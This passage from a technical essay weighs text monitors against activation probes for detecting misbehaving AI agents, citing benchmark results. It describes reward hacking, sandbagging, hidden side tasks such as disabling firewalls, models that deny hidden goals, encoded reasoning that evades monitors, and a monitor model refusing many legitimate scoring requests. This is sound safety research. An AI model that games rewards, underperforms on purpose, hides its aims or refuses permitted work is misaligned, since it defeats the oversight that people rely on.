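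Other benchmarks define harm differently. *BAITBENCH* (2026) labels runs by outcome. It counts a submitted solution as reward hacking if the solution scores well without meeting the real objective, even if unintentionally, but it doesn't count exploits that the agent tried and did not submit. In HackBench, from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the label depends on whether the agent got its score by subverting the measurement. METR labels attempts, successful or not, and acknowledges that these can be ambiguous. *RH-Detect* (2026) took 167 hacking transcripts from MALT, more than METR's 103 unprompted examples, so it must have counted other runs as well.

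Labels based on intent create irreducible error whenever agents with different aims act identically. An agent that deliberately fails a task may produce the same transcript as one that cannot do it. METR warns that real sandbagging may be impossible to detect from single transcripts. Detecting it might require comparing an agent's performance across tasks, which would change what the monitor observes.

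*The Agent Knew* (2026) proves a result for an extreme case, in which two versions of a task differ in one fact that determines whether an action is a violation. Until that fact appears, the transcripts have the same distribution in both versions, so every monitor has an AUROC of 0.5.

### Splitting the runs and checking the labels

The developer should next split the data by task family, so that no family has runs in both the training and test sets. MALT has 86 families, 30 of them public. A nearest-neighbor estimator should also ignore neighbors from the same family.

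The number of families also limits how precise any result can be. Suppose the 2,690 reviewed runs were spread evenly over the 86 families, and a monitor's errors on two runs from the same family had a correlation of 0.1. The runs would then provide only as much information as about 670 independent runs. The developer should resample whole families instead of single runs so that the confidence intervals account for this correlation.

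The choice of agent can also distort the estimate. METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all the sandbagging-related prompts, while the full dataset covers 21 models. A classifier that recognized this model's style could separate many of the sandbagging runs from the benign ones without detecting any sandbagging. The estimated floor would then be too low for detecting sandbagging itself. Using only benign runs by the same model on the same tasks would fix this but leave fewer runs.

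METR's method for finding reward hacks has a similar effect. METR searched for unusual scores and words such as "cheating" and "exploit", then had people review the results. Its examples probably underrepresent inconspicuous hacks, so the floor for all reward hacking may be higher than the floor for these examples.

Another 8,229 runs in MALT are only presumed benign, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That is roughly 490 runs, almost five times the number of confirmed reward hacks. Suppose a developer used these runs as the harmless class, and the mislabeled ones looked like the confirmed harmful ones. The total variation between the classes would shrink by 6%, and the balanced floor would become:

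measured floor = 3% + 0.94 × true floor

Even if the true floor were zero, the measured floor would be 3%. The assumption behind this correction is also doubtful, because people make more labeling mistakes where classes are hard to distinguish, as Renggli and colleagues point out. The reviewed runs are therefore the better choice.

The reviewed labels also need an audit, in which people who do not know the original labels relabel a random sample. If they check 300 runs and find no mistakes, the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Repeated verdicts from one language model are a poor substitute. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that estimating an overall rate from a labeled random sample requires fewer assumptions than modeling such verdicts.

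The audit should also record which cases are ambiguous. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, GPT-5 missed 16.7% of the hacks and flagged 1% of the honest solutions. All the misses and most of the false positives were ambiguous edge cases. A clearer definition might reduce the error on such cases more than a better monitor would, so the developer should report the floor with and without them.

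### Estimates and their limits

The developer can then run several estimators on several embeddings. Agreement between the nearest-neighbor and spanning-tree methods would add little evidence, since both converge to the same quantity. Soft-label methods would require new ratings, because METR reports no vote counts for its labels.

Adding known label noise is a useful check on every estimator. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extended this test to balanced error and AUROC. If the developer replaces a share ν of the labels at random, keeping the overall proportion of harmful labels the same, then:

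new balanced floor = (1 − ν) × old balanced floor + ν/2

For reward hacking in MALT, the original balanced floor is between zero and about 9%, so replacing half the labels would raise it to between 25% and 29.5%. An estimate of 35% would then show that the method is faulty, though an estimate inside the range would not prove that it works.

MALT is too small for a precise estimate. Wheat and colleagues looked for methods whose errors would stay within a 5-point range 95% of the time. In their simulations, this took at least 1,000 examples per class, and 2,500 when each example had only four values. MALT has 103 unprompted reward hacks and 1,014 confirmed benign runs, and a typical text embedding has hundreds of values. The sandbagging comparison has at least 1,000 harmful runs, but most of its examples are artificial.

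Even the best monitor's error is uncertain. If the 103 reward hacks were independent, a measured miss rate of 13% would be consistent with a true rate between about 8% and 21%. At a false positive rate of 5%, the balanced error could therefore be between about 6% and 13%. The developer should report this interval beside the one for the floor, along with the view, label and population. With MALT, the comparison might reveal a large excess error, but it could not show that the error of a monitor for reward hacking was within 2 percentage points of the floor.

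### When the floor can be calculated

On some benchmarks, a developer can calculate the likelihood ratio of each transcript instead of using these estimators. Suppose one model produces all the runs, with a secret prompt to do harm in the harmful runs and an ordinary prompt in the harmless ones, and the monitor cannot see the prompt.

The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probability of each action the agent takes and of each result the environment returns. The environment responds to the agent's commands and never sees the prompt. Its terms are therefore the same for both prompts, and they cancel:

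Λ(run) = product over all steps of P(action | history, secret prompt) / P(action | history, ordinary prompt)

The history contains the task and all earlier actions and results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, uses the same kind of ratio to evaluate one way of choosing actions using data collected with another. *InterQ-RL* (2026) states the ratio for language agents that use tools. Both sets of runs must have the same tasks and environment.

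Suppose an agent takes four actions. One is a command that the agent runs with probability 60% under the secret prompt and 2% under the ordinary one, a ratio of 30. If the ratios for the other three actions are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, the run's likelihood ratio Λ is their product, about 24. If half of all runs are harmful, the posterior probability that this run is harmful is Λ/(1 + Λ), or about 96%.

The model's own token probabilities supply every number in this calculation, including the exact soft labels that human raters could not provide. Averaging min(η, 1 − η) over about 4,600 independent runs estimates the floor to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) notes that multiplying ratios over a long run can produce high variance when training agents, but here the variance is limited because each run contributes at most one half to the average.

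Flagging runs in order of Λ also gives the best possible monitor at every false positive rate. The developer can cap the false positive rate at, say, 1% and compare this monitor's miss rate with the actual monitor's. If the two miss rates are equal, apart from sampling error, no better classifier exists for that benchmark and view.

### Complications

**Hidden reasoning.** If the monitor sees the agent's reasoning, the reasoning adds more terms to the product. If it sees only the actions, the developer has to average over all the reasoning that could have led to them. Suppose that under the secret prompt the agent plans sabotage half the time and then runs a certain command with probability 90%. In all other cases, including every run without the secret prompt, it runs the command with probability 2%. The average under the secret prompt is 46%, so the command has a ratio of 46% to 2%, or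 23.

When earlier reasoning stays in the agent's context, it affects later actions too, so the developer must average over the reasoning of the whole run. There are too many possible lines of reasoning to list, and a small sample of them gives noisy ratios. This noise tends to make runs look more clear-cut than they are and the estimated floor too low.

The calculation with visible reasoning still gives a valid lower bound for action-only monitors, since hiding information cannot lower the floor. But agents often mention a secret instruction in their reasoning, which would bring this bound close to zero. METR had a language model edit out such mentions. The edited text is no longer sampled from the agent's own probabilities, so the formula does not apply to it.

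**Many possible goals.** A benchmark may use many secret prompts. The overall ratio for harmful runs is then the average of the ratios for each prompt, weighted by how often that prompt occurs. If a transcript has a ratio of 1,000 for one of 100 equally common prompts and a ratio of 1 for the other 99, its overall ratio is about 11. Detecting watermarks in AI-written text poses the same problem. The ideal detector would have to sum over every prompt that could have produced the text, so *TANGO* (2026) uses approximations instead.

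**Selection by success.** If the developer keeps only the harmful runs that succeeded, the ratio becomes:

new Λ = Λ × P(success | transcript, secret prompt) / P(success | secret prompt)

If half of the instructed runs succeed and the transcript always reveals the outcome, the ratio doubles for transcripts that show success and falls to zero for the rest. If success depends on something the transcript doesn't show, the developer needs to know how the environment behaves, as well as the agent's probabilities, to calculate the ratio.

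The best possible classifier for a benchmark knows the exact secret prompts and how often each occurs, which real monitors do not. Xu tested a case in which the leaked value was always of the right kind, but the benchmark's program had chosen it in advance. Anyone who knew the choice could detect every leak, so the floor was zero. The language models scored 49.8%, and no monitor with only general knowledge could have done better than guessing. A large gap between a monitor's error and an exact floor may therefore reflect missing knowledge of the benchmark's quirks, which would not help in deployment.

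MALT's unprompted reward hacks cannot be used in this calculation because they came from the same kind of prompt as the benign runs. For sandbagging, a developer could generate new runs with a model whose token probabilities are available. But DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models followed METR's prompts far less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

Asking a language model to guess the probabilities is easier. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) describes a monitor that picks out the critical parts of a run and estimates how likely each would be from a benign agent and from a malicious one. A monitor that uses these guesses may work well, but its error is only another upper bound on the floor.

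An exact floor also applies only to the benchmark. A model with a secret prompt may act differently from one that has developed a harmful goal in training, and a deployed monitor would face new goals and new tasks.

### When agents change

An agent that adapts to its monitor changes the distributions of harmful and harmless runs, so a floor measured earlier may no longer hold. METR cautions that its monitors' results may be too optimistic if models learn to hide their intentions better than they do in its prompted examples.

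If the harmless runs stay the same and the total variation distance between old and new harmful runs is ε, the balanced floor changes by at most ε/2. With ε = 0.2, a floor of 5% could move to anywhere between 0% and 15%. But to use this limit, a developer must show that ε is small, which means ruling out undiscovered differences between the old and new runs.

Regular audits are more practical. Ameur and colleagues propose checking a random sample of runs, chosen with known probabilities, and tracking the results with a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid however often someone looks at it. They have not yet tried the full procedure on real agent evaluations with live language-model judges. Such an audit could detect a rise in a deployed monitor's error, but not whether it came from a higher floor or more excess error.

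## Can internal states reveal what behavior does not?

A language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token it reads or writes. An internal-state monitor uses these numbers to classify a run, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier that developers train on the activations without changing the model. Monitoring activations has its own irreducible error, which can be lower than that of monitoring text only if the activations depend on something the text monitor doesn't see.

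### One model's tokens and activations

Let T be all the tokens that a model processed in a run, including its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its reasoning. The model uses its weights, the numbers learned in training, to compute activations from these tokens and then probabilities for the next token. The next token is sampled randomly from these probabilities, but T includes the result. For a fixed model, the activations A are therefore a function of T.

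In this respect, activations are like a summary of a transcript, which can never have a lower floor than the transcript itself. For the same runs and labels:

floor given T ≤ floor given A

This holds even though ordinary text monitors can't compute the activations without a copy of the model, because the floor also applies to classifiers that include one. Adding activations to a monitor that already sees T doesn't lower its floor either, because they don't change the posterior. The floor given A alone may even be higher than the floor given T, since a probe often reads only a few of the model's layers at the last few tokens.

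*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests whether recorded tokens are enough in practice. It compares monitors trained on activations from live runs with monitors trained on activations recreated by feeding the recorded tokens to the same model. In five training runs with Qwen3-14B, the two kinds of monitor performed almost identically. Different hardware or software can change activations slightly through rounding, but these changes are unrelated to whether an action is harmful, so they can't help a monitor.

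Activations can contain information that the tokens do not if someone changes the activations from outside. In another test, Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector, with a randomly chosen plus or minus sign, to a model's activations and trained monitors to report the sign. The monitors succeeded, although the text did not reveal it. In ordinary runs, nobody interferes with the activations this way.

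That leaves three ways in which internal states could help:

- **Omitted tokens:** the monitor's text leaves out something that the model processed, such as the system prompt.
- **Unknown weights:** the same text could come from different models, and the label depends on which one wrote it.
- **Difficult extraction:** the text contains the necessary information, but the monitor can't work it out.

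Activations can lower a text monitor's irreducible error if the monitor is missing some of the model's tokens or does not know its weights. If the monitor has this information and the only difficulty is extracting the relevant part, activations can reduce its excess error but not its irreducible error.

### How much can another view add?

Anwar and colleagues, whose bound on the shortfall of actual monitors appeared earlier, also derived a limit on how much reading an agent's reasoning can improve the best monitor of its prompt. Their argument works for any additional view, including activations. If X is the text that the monitor sees and Y is the label, then:

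floor given X − floor given X and A ≤ √(2 × I(Y; A | X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; A | X) measures how much the activations reveal about the label beyond what the text reveals. The formula requires it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

To derive the limit, suppose a run has probability η of being harmful given the text, and the activations change this to η′. The best decision's chance of being right then improves by at most |η′ − η|. Pinsker's inequality, which also underlies the earlier bound, limits this difference to the square root of half the KL divergence between the two probabilities. The average divergence over all runs is I, so the average improvement is at most √(I/2), which is half the limit that Anwar and colleagues state.

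When X contains every token that one fixed model processed, I is zero and so is the gain. When something is missing, call it M, whether it consists of tokens, the identity of the weights or both. The activations are a function of X and M, so:

I(Y; A | X) ≤ I(Y; M | X)

Activations can't add more information about the label than the tokens or weights the text monitor is missing, so in principle a developer could do at least as well by giving the monitor those instead.

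The limit can rule out a large gain, but it doesn't predict its actual size. In the hypothetical company's example, the log of push destinations added 0.094 nats of information on average. The formula with √(2I) allows the floor to fall by up to 43 percentage points, but it fell by 6. The less useful log, which split the pushes into two groups with the same best decision, added 0.007 nats. The formula allows a fall of up to 12 points, but the floor didn't fall.

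Using the limit also requires an estimate of I. The obvious method is to train one classifier on the text and another on the text and activations, then subtract the second classifier's loss from the first's. Either loss may be above its lowest possible value, so the difference can be too high or too low. For example, a poorly trained text classifier can make the activations seem to add information that the text already contains.

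### Information that a monitor can use

Mutual information counts everything in a view, however much computation it takes to extract. In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of usable information for classifiers of limited power. It requires choosing a family of classifiers, such as all linear probes or all prompts for one language model:

usable information = lowest loss without the view − lowest loss with the view

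The loss is cross-entropy, and both minimums are over the chosen family. If the family contains every possible classifier, usable information equals mutual information.

For example, suppose a user tells an agent to turn a firewall on or off, and the agent then turns it on or off. A run is labeled harmful if the agent does the opposite of the instruction, and all four combinations of instruction and action are equally common. The instruction and the action together determine the label, so they contain one bit of information about it, but neither gives any information about it alone. A linear classifier gives each fact a weight and adds the results, so it can do no better than assign every run a 50% probability of harm, and the information it can use is zero.

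Now suppose the agent's activations include a number that is 1 when the action contradicts the instruction and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can read the label from this number, so the number provides one bit of usable information. Because the agent computes the number from the text, it can't add mutual information about the label, but it puts the information already in the text into a form that a simple classifier can use.

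A capable language model would detect the contradiction from the text. The same activations would therefore give a large gain over a weak text monitor but none over a strong one, even though the irreducible error is the same in both comparisons.

Even strong monitors might have difficulty with some text, such as reasoning in a code that only the agent understands. The agent's activations might represent the decoded meaning, but the agent's own model, used as a monitor, can also read the code. Anwar and colleagues cite a finding by Stickland and Korbak that a model trained to conceal its reasoning in this way was its own best monitor. Using the agent's model as the monitor requires its weights but not a probe.

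### When the text monitor misses the instructions

The earlier example counted a run as harmful whenever the agent had a secret instruction, and the floor for the transcripts was 17.5%. The agents' activations might reveal the instruction, since the model computed them after reading it. If they do, using them would lower the floor to zero, but so would showing the text monitor the agent's system prompt.

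Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors in this kind of situation. They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, labeled by whether a model had said something it had reason to believe was false. Most of the transcripts ended with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. To monitor an agent, they added a similar question after each step, asking whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

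They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena and on BashArena, a collection of system administration tasks. In some runs, the agent's system prompt included a hidden side task, such as transferring money or disabling a firewall. With a large Qwen model as the agent, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976.

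The text monitors received the user's request, the agent's messages and tool calls, and earlier tool results, but not the agent's reasoning or system prompt. The probes used activations from a context that included the system prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues had removed the benchmark's repeated reminders of the side task because these would have made detection nearly trivial, but the system prompt still described the task. That description would have identified the runs with a side task, so a text monitor that had it would only have needed to find where the agent began the task. The probes' small advantage might therefore come from tokens the text monitors didn't receive. The study doesn't test whether the advantage would disappear if both kinds of monitor had the same tokens.

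Consistent with this explanation, the best probe's lead over the best text monitor on BashArena was larger for the agent whose visible text rarely mentioned the side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues searched that text for phrases such as "side task" and found them in 125 to 423 of the Qwen agent's 628 runs for each side task, but in only 8 to 24 of Kimi K3's. The probe's lead on the same steps was 0.004 for Qwen and 0.013 for Kimi K3, although other differences between the two agents might explain this.

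The gaps in AUROC are small, but the differences in detection rate are larger at a low false positive rate. At a 1% false positive rate on BashArena, the probe detected 73% of the Qwen agent's harmful steps, compared with 35% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 42% for the Qwen model monitoring its own text. But on SHADE-Arena, with Kimi K3 as the agent, the text monitor GPT-6.1 Sol detected 65.1%, slightly more than the best probe's 64.5%.

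The main comparison leaves out some of the strongest text monitors because they or their providers blocked too many requests. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score 3,434 of the Qwen agent's 21,720 steps on SHADE-Arena, including about half of the harmful steps. An appendix reports results with each refusal counted as the highest suspicion score, but this doesn't show how well the model would have scored those steps. The text monitors also used a fixed prompt, while the probes were trained on about 153,000 labeled examples.

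The labels add further uncertainty. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged each step from that step's text alone, and every step after the first side-task step counted as harmful. The judge agreed with its original labels on an estimated 97.3% of SHADE-Arena steps when the researchers also showed it the agent's reasoning, and on 98.6% when they repeated the original request. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed 40 disputed labels using the full transcript, and agreed with the original label on 9 steps and with the label based on the reasoning on 22. Errors of this size could matter when the AUROC gap is only 0.01, but they could explain the gap only if they affected probes and text monitors differently.

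### When different models write the same words

In the study, internal states had the clearest advantage in detecting lies about hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues used models that developers had trained to pursue a known goal and deny having it. Two such models denied having the same goal, but only one had it. After the researchers removed the models' reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure. A probe still separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest answers.

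If the wording doesn't reveal which model wrote a denial, the balanced floor for text is 50%. The probe's balanced error was 4.5%, so the floor for activations must be far below 50%, apart from sampling error. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with unsuccessful text monitors, because we can work out the floor for text without testing any monitors.

The only fact missing from the text was which model had spoken. A monitor given this fact and each model's goal could have labeled every denial correctly without using activations. In practice, a developer may not know whether training has given a model a hidden goal. The probe did not need this information, and Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained it on kinds of falsehood other than these denials.

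They also built a single model whose goal depended on the last line of its system prompt. If that line identified the user as an enterprise customer, the model recommended renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denied doing so when asked. If the line identified a free user, the model had no such goal. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users.

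Because this was one fixed model, the system prompt and the question determined whether a denial was a lie. A text monitor given both could have learned the rule from labeled examples. A monitor without such examples would have had access to the word "enterprise" but not to its meaning for this model, which was stored in the model's weights.

A developer with access to the weights can question the model instead of reading its activations. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities for "No" and "Yes". Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the main probe. At a 2% false positive rate, the median detection rate was 39% for questioning and 40% for the probe. In this test, the advantage over a text monitor that didn't know the goals seems to come mainly from access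 to the model, since asking it a question worked about as well as reading its activations.

The results varied considerably between the eight models. For a model trained to give wrong answers to math questions in English, the probe had an AUROC of only 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the transcript included an earlier example of the model giving such an answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had this goal until it saw an example. A probe for false statements can't detect a harmful tendency that the model doesn't represent as a fact about itself.

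### When the text is enough but hard to use

Researchers often train probes to predict labels that depend only on the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o assigned the labels by reading the conversations, so activations could make the evidence in the text easier to use but couldn't add to it.

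The probes read activations from Llama-3.3-70B and performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text. They needed about a millionth as much computation, because Llama had already computed the activations while answering the user. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. Llama-3.3-70B was among the text monitors with the highest AUROC, so prompting it to judge the text worked better than probing its activations.

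The probes behind these results were trained only on synthetic conversations. Adding as few as 32 labeled examples of the kind of conversation being tested improved them significantly, and with enough examples they outperformed the prompted Llama. McKenzie and colleagues also combined the two methods by sending the probe's most uncertain cases to a language model and averaging the two scores. This worked better than either method alone for the same amount of computation. They infer that probes and language models make different errors, which suggests that both had room to improve on the same conversations.

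Hollinsworth and colleagues' test of political censorship also concerns extraction. They put 90 politically sensitive questions to models developed in China, and the models sometimes gave false answers. All their probes detected the false answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. They describe text monitoring as ineffective here because they assume that every available monitor shares the same censorship. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers by reading them, so a text monitor with the right knowledge could also have detected the false ones. The error floor for text monitors was therefore low, even though some of them would have failed.

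Oldfield and colleagues' main experiment isolates the value of a model's original activations more carefully. Each model read a forum post and answered whether its author had behaved wrongly, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that the user thought the author was in the wrong. The researchers kept only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer. The monitor then had to judge whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

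The monitor was a small addition to the model's weights, and the researchers switched it on only after the model had answered. It could read everything that the model had computed but couldn't change the answer. They trained separate monitors on the original activations and on activations from three altered versions of the conversation:

| Version | What the researchers changed | AUROC across four models |
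|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Serialized | put the same text into a single user message | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| System-prompted | added a note that the conversation was a replay | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Paraphrased | reworded the post | 0.87 to 0.91 |

Every monitor had to predict what happened in the original conversation. The original activations gave the best average result for every model, but they beat the best altered version by between 0.004 and 0.014. For one model, Gemma-4-12B, the 95% confidence interval for this difference included zero.

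The serialized and system-prompted versions contain the original text word for word, so a perfect classifier could recover the original tokens, run the model and obtain the original activations. Both versions therefore have the same floor as the original, and the small advantage must come from lower excess error. Rewording the post, however, discards the exact words, which sometimes matter. In 13% to 17% of the test cases, depending on the model, rewording changed whether the hint had made a difference.

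These sensitive cases were harder for every monitor, but the original activations often had a larger advantage on them. All the monitors in that comparison saw the original wording, so missing words can't explain this larger advantage. A simpler method, which used only how strongly the model favored its answer, scored up to 0.275 lower in AUROC on these cases than on the rest. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know why the original activations help.

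In a second task, an agent read a false note saying that a human reviewer had already approved a proposed code change, then decided whether to accept the change. With Qwen3-14B, the original activations gave an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.93 for the best altered version. With Gemma-4-12B, the AUROCs were 0.80 and 0.79.

The experiment shows that most of the monitors' performance doesn't require the exact computation that produced the answer. It doesn't compare activations with text alone, because the monitors of the altered conversations also read activations from the same model. A separate language model that read only the text might have done much worse, or just as well.

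### Better evidence or better training?

*The Agent Knew* compared internal-state monitors with text monitors at forecasting whether an agent would lie, using 959 new runs that contained 65 lies. A combination of internal-state monitors had an AUROC of 0.851, while a language model that read the agent's reasoning without any special training had 0.675. A text classifier trained on the same labels as the internal-state monitors reached 0.816, which closed about 80% of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference ran from −0.02 to 0.10, so the trained classifier might be as good as the internal-state monitors.

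In the data used to develop these forecasts, text did better than activations for Gemma-4 (0.90 against 0.84), but activations did better for gpt-oss (0.82 against 0.79). When the researchers put gpt-oss under pressure to disguise its reasoning, activations reached 0.88, compared with 0.82 for a text classifier that saw the reasoning and 0.71 for one that saw only the actions. The gap between 0.71 and 0.88 may be due both to the tokens the actions-only classifier didn't see and to the difficulty of extracting the relevant information from those it did.

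Weak text baselines can make activations look more valuable than they are. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used probes to predict which agent runs would fail, so that a developer could stop them early. In one setting, the probe produced savings of 41.6%, compared with 9.9% for a monitor based on behavior. Adding the behavioral features to the probe gave no further improvement. But the behavioral monitor used only a few features that took little compute to extract, and a language model that read the whole transcript might have found much more.

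*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews several benchmarks and concludes that access to internal states has helped less than researchers hoped when the transcript is already enough to determine the answer. In one of these benchmarks, AuditBench, which contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, tools that only interacted with the models were better at finding these behaviors than tools that read their activations. In another study, on models trained to keep secrets, writing the beginning of a model's reply and letting the model continue revealed more than internal methods did.

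Interacting with a model this way produces new text that a monitor of a finished transcript doesn't have. These results therefore show another way to use the weights, but not that the original transcripts contained the answer.

The review also describes Pando, a benchmark designed to test whether an apparent gain from internal states comes from better elicitation, meaning a better way of getting an answer out of a model. It uses some models trained to explain their decisions faithfully, some trained to give no explanation and some trained to give a misleading one. If an internal method helps only when the explanation is missing or misleading, it may provide information that the model's words don't. If it helps equally when the explanation is faithful, the text method probably just used the wrong question.

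Oldfield and colleagues cite two more 2026 studies that found no consistent gain. Li and colleagues tested methods that translate activations into words and found that monitors with only the text did just as well on factual questions. Karvonen and colleagues found that access to activations didn't improve predictions of how a model's behavior would change. A model's tokens determine its activations, which would explain both results if the text monitors had all the relevant tokens and were good enough to use them.

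A probe's failure is no more conclusive than a text monitor's. Cooney and colleagues tested probes on seven models with hidden goals, and their best probe had a median AUROC of only 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues reached 0.94 on the same collection of models with a larger probe and far more varied training data. Better probes may not account for the whole difference, because the two studies used somewhat different questions and Cooney and colleagues averaged their results over additional models. But Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes were still improving on agent tasks when the training data ran out, so even their results don't establish the lowest error achievable from activations.

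## When does a floor justify moving to internal-state monitoring?

A high floor for text monitoring is neither sufficient nor necessary to justify monitoring a model's internal states.

A floor alone doesn't justify moving to internal-state monitoring, because the agent may lack the same information that the monitor lacks. In the hypothetical company's transcripts, most of the pushes that leaked code went to public repositories. If the agent never learned which repositories were public, its activations don't contain that information either, so a probe can't get below the 10.5% floor. A log of the destinations would still lower the floor to 4.5%.

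Internal-state monitoring can be justified without a floor. Even when the text is enough to decide every case, a probe can screen every run with little compute and leave the difficult ones to a slower monitor.

An estimate of the floor is more useful for deciding what to fix first.

### What to fix first

Wrong labels distort every other comparison, so a developer should check them first. Suppose the company's monitor disagrees with the labels on 105 of 1,000 runs, and an audit finds that the label was wrong in 80 of them. The company should correct the labels. A probe wouldn't help, since no monitor can predict random mistakes, and a probe trained on systematic mistakes learns to repeat them. Labels from a language model that read the transcripts can also favor a similar text monitor over a probe. The auditors should also check a random sample of the runs where the monitor and the label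 agree, because both can be wrong.

Suppose the labels are right, the monitor is wrong on 22.5% of runs and the estimated floor is 10.5%. The company should improve the monitor with a better prompt, a stronger model or training on labeled runs. The best evidence of a gap between the monitor's error and the floor is another classifier with a lower error on held-out runs. A low value from a lower-bound formula is weaker evidence, because the true floor may be much higher. A probe is one way to close the gap, but the company should also try a text classifier trained on the same labels.

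If the monitor's error is 11% and it sees only part of the evidence, the company should give it more. The agent's written reasoning may show what it intended, logs show what its commands did, and its other runs may reveal deliberate underperformance. Extra text can also make a monitor worse, so the company should measure the error again after adding it. Monitoring internal states is reasonable when the company can't supply the missing information as text, as with a hidden goal that the agent learned in training and that is stored in its weights.

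The hardest case is a monitor that reads the relevant logs and every token that one known model processed, and whose error is still close to the estimated floor. If the estimate is correct, neither a better monitor nor a probe can reduce the error, since the tokens determine the activations. The company would have to rely on other measures, such as requiring approval for every push. But floor estimates for agent transcripts can easily be too high, so they don't justify ruling out a probe that is easy to try. If adding a probe reduced the error, that would show the text monitor had been above its floor.

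### Probes in production

The published evidence from deployed probes concerns users who ask a model for dangerous help, so the error rates may not carry over to agents that cause harm on their own. The evidence does show how much compute probes use and how their mistakes differ from those of text monitors.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that guards against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go to a text classifier, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. It cost about an eighth as much as a version whose first stage was a small language model instead of the probe.

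Paid attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the version with a probe, compared with five in 569,000 against the version without one. At the rate for the version without a probe, they would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, so this result doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to attack.

A test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts gives better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Combining the probe with a text classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores using the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.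 The labels came from language models that judged each response's harmfulness from its text, so the probe probably helped by making better use of the text, not by adding information about the label.

At Google, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings guided the design of probes that Google has since deployed. The best probes performed about as well overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, the two methods missed different attacks:

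| Type of attack | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Missed by the selected probe | Missed by a standard attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| Very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 87.9% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 13.5% | 26.3% | 35.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Requests hidden in a story | 20.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash also flagged more harmless cybersecurity questions than the selected probe (14% against 7%), so it may have lower miss rates in two of the rows partly because it flags more often in general.

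### Replace the text monitor or add to it?

One argument for replacing text monitors is that text may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic and others worry that models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. For a fixed model, unwritten reasoning need not raise the floor, but it can raise a text monitor's excess error, because the monitor may have to run the model to work out what the model computed.

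*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports that probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' reasoning. This is evidence that adding probes can fill this gap, but it doesn't support removing the text monitor, which may catch cases that the probes miss.

The main objection to replacement is that internal methods are not reliable enough yet. According to Lindsey's update, monitoring activations can already help catch problems that text monitoring may miss, but it can't yet serve as the main line of defense.

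Some internal methods translate activations into text, and their training suggests one reason for caution. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods, but a monitor that has to act within seconds may not be able to do the same.

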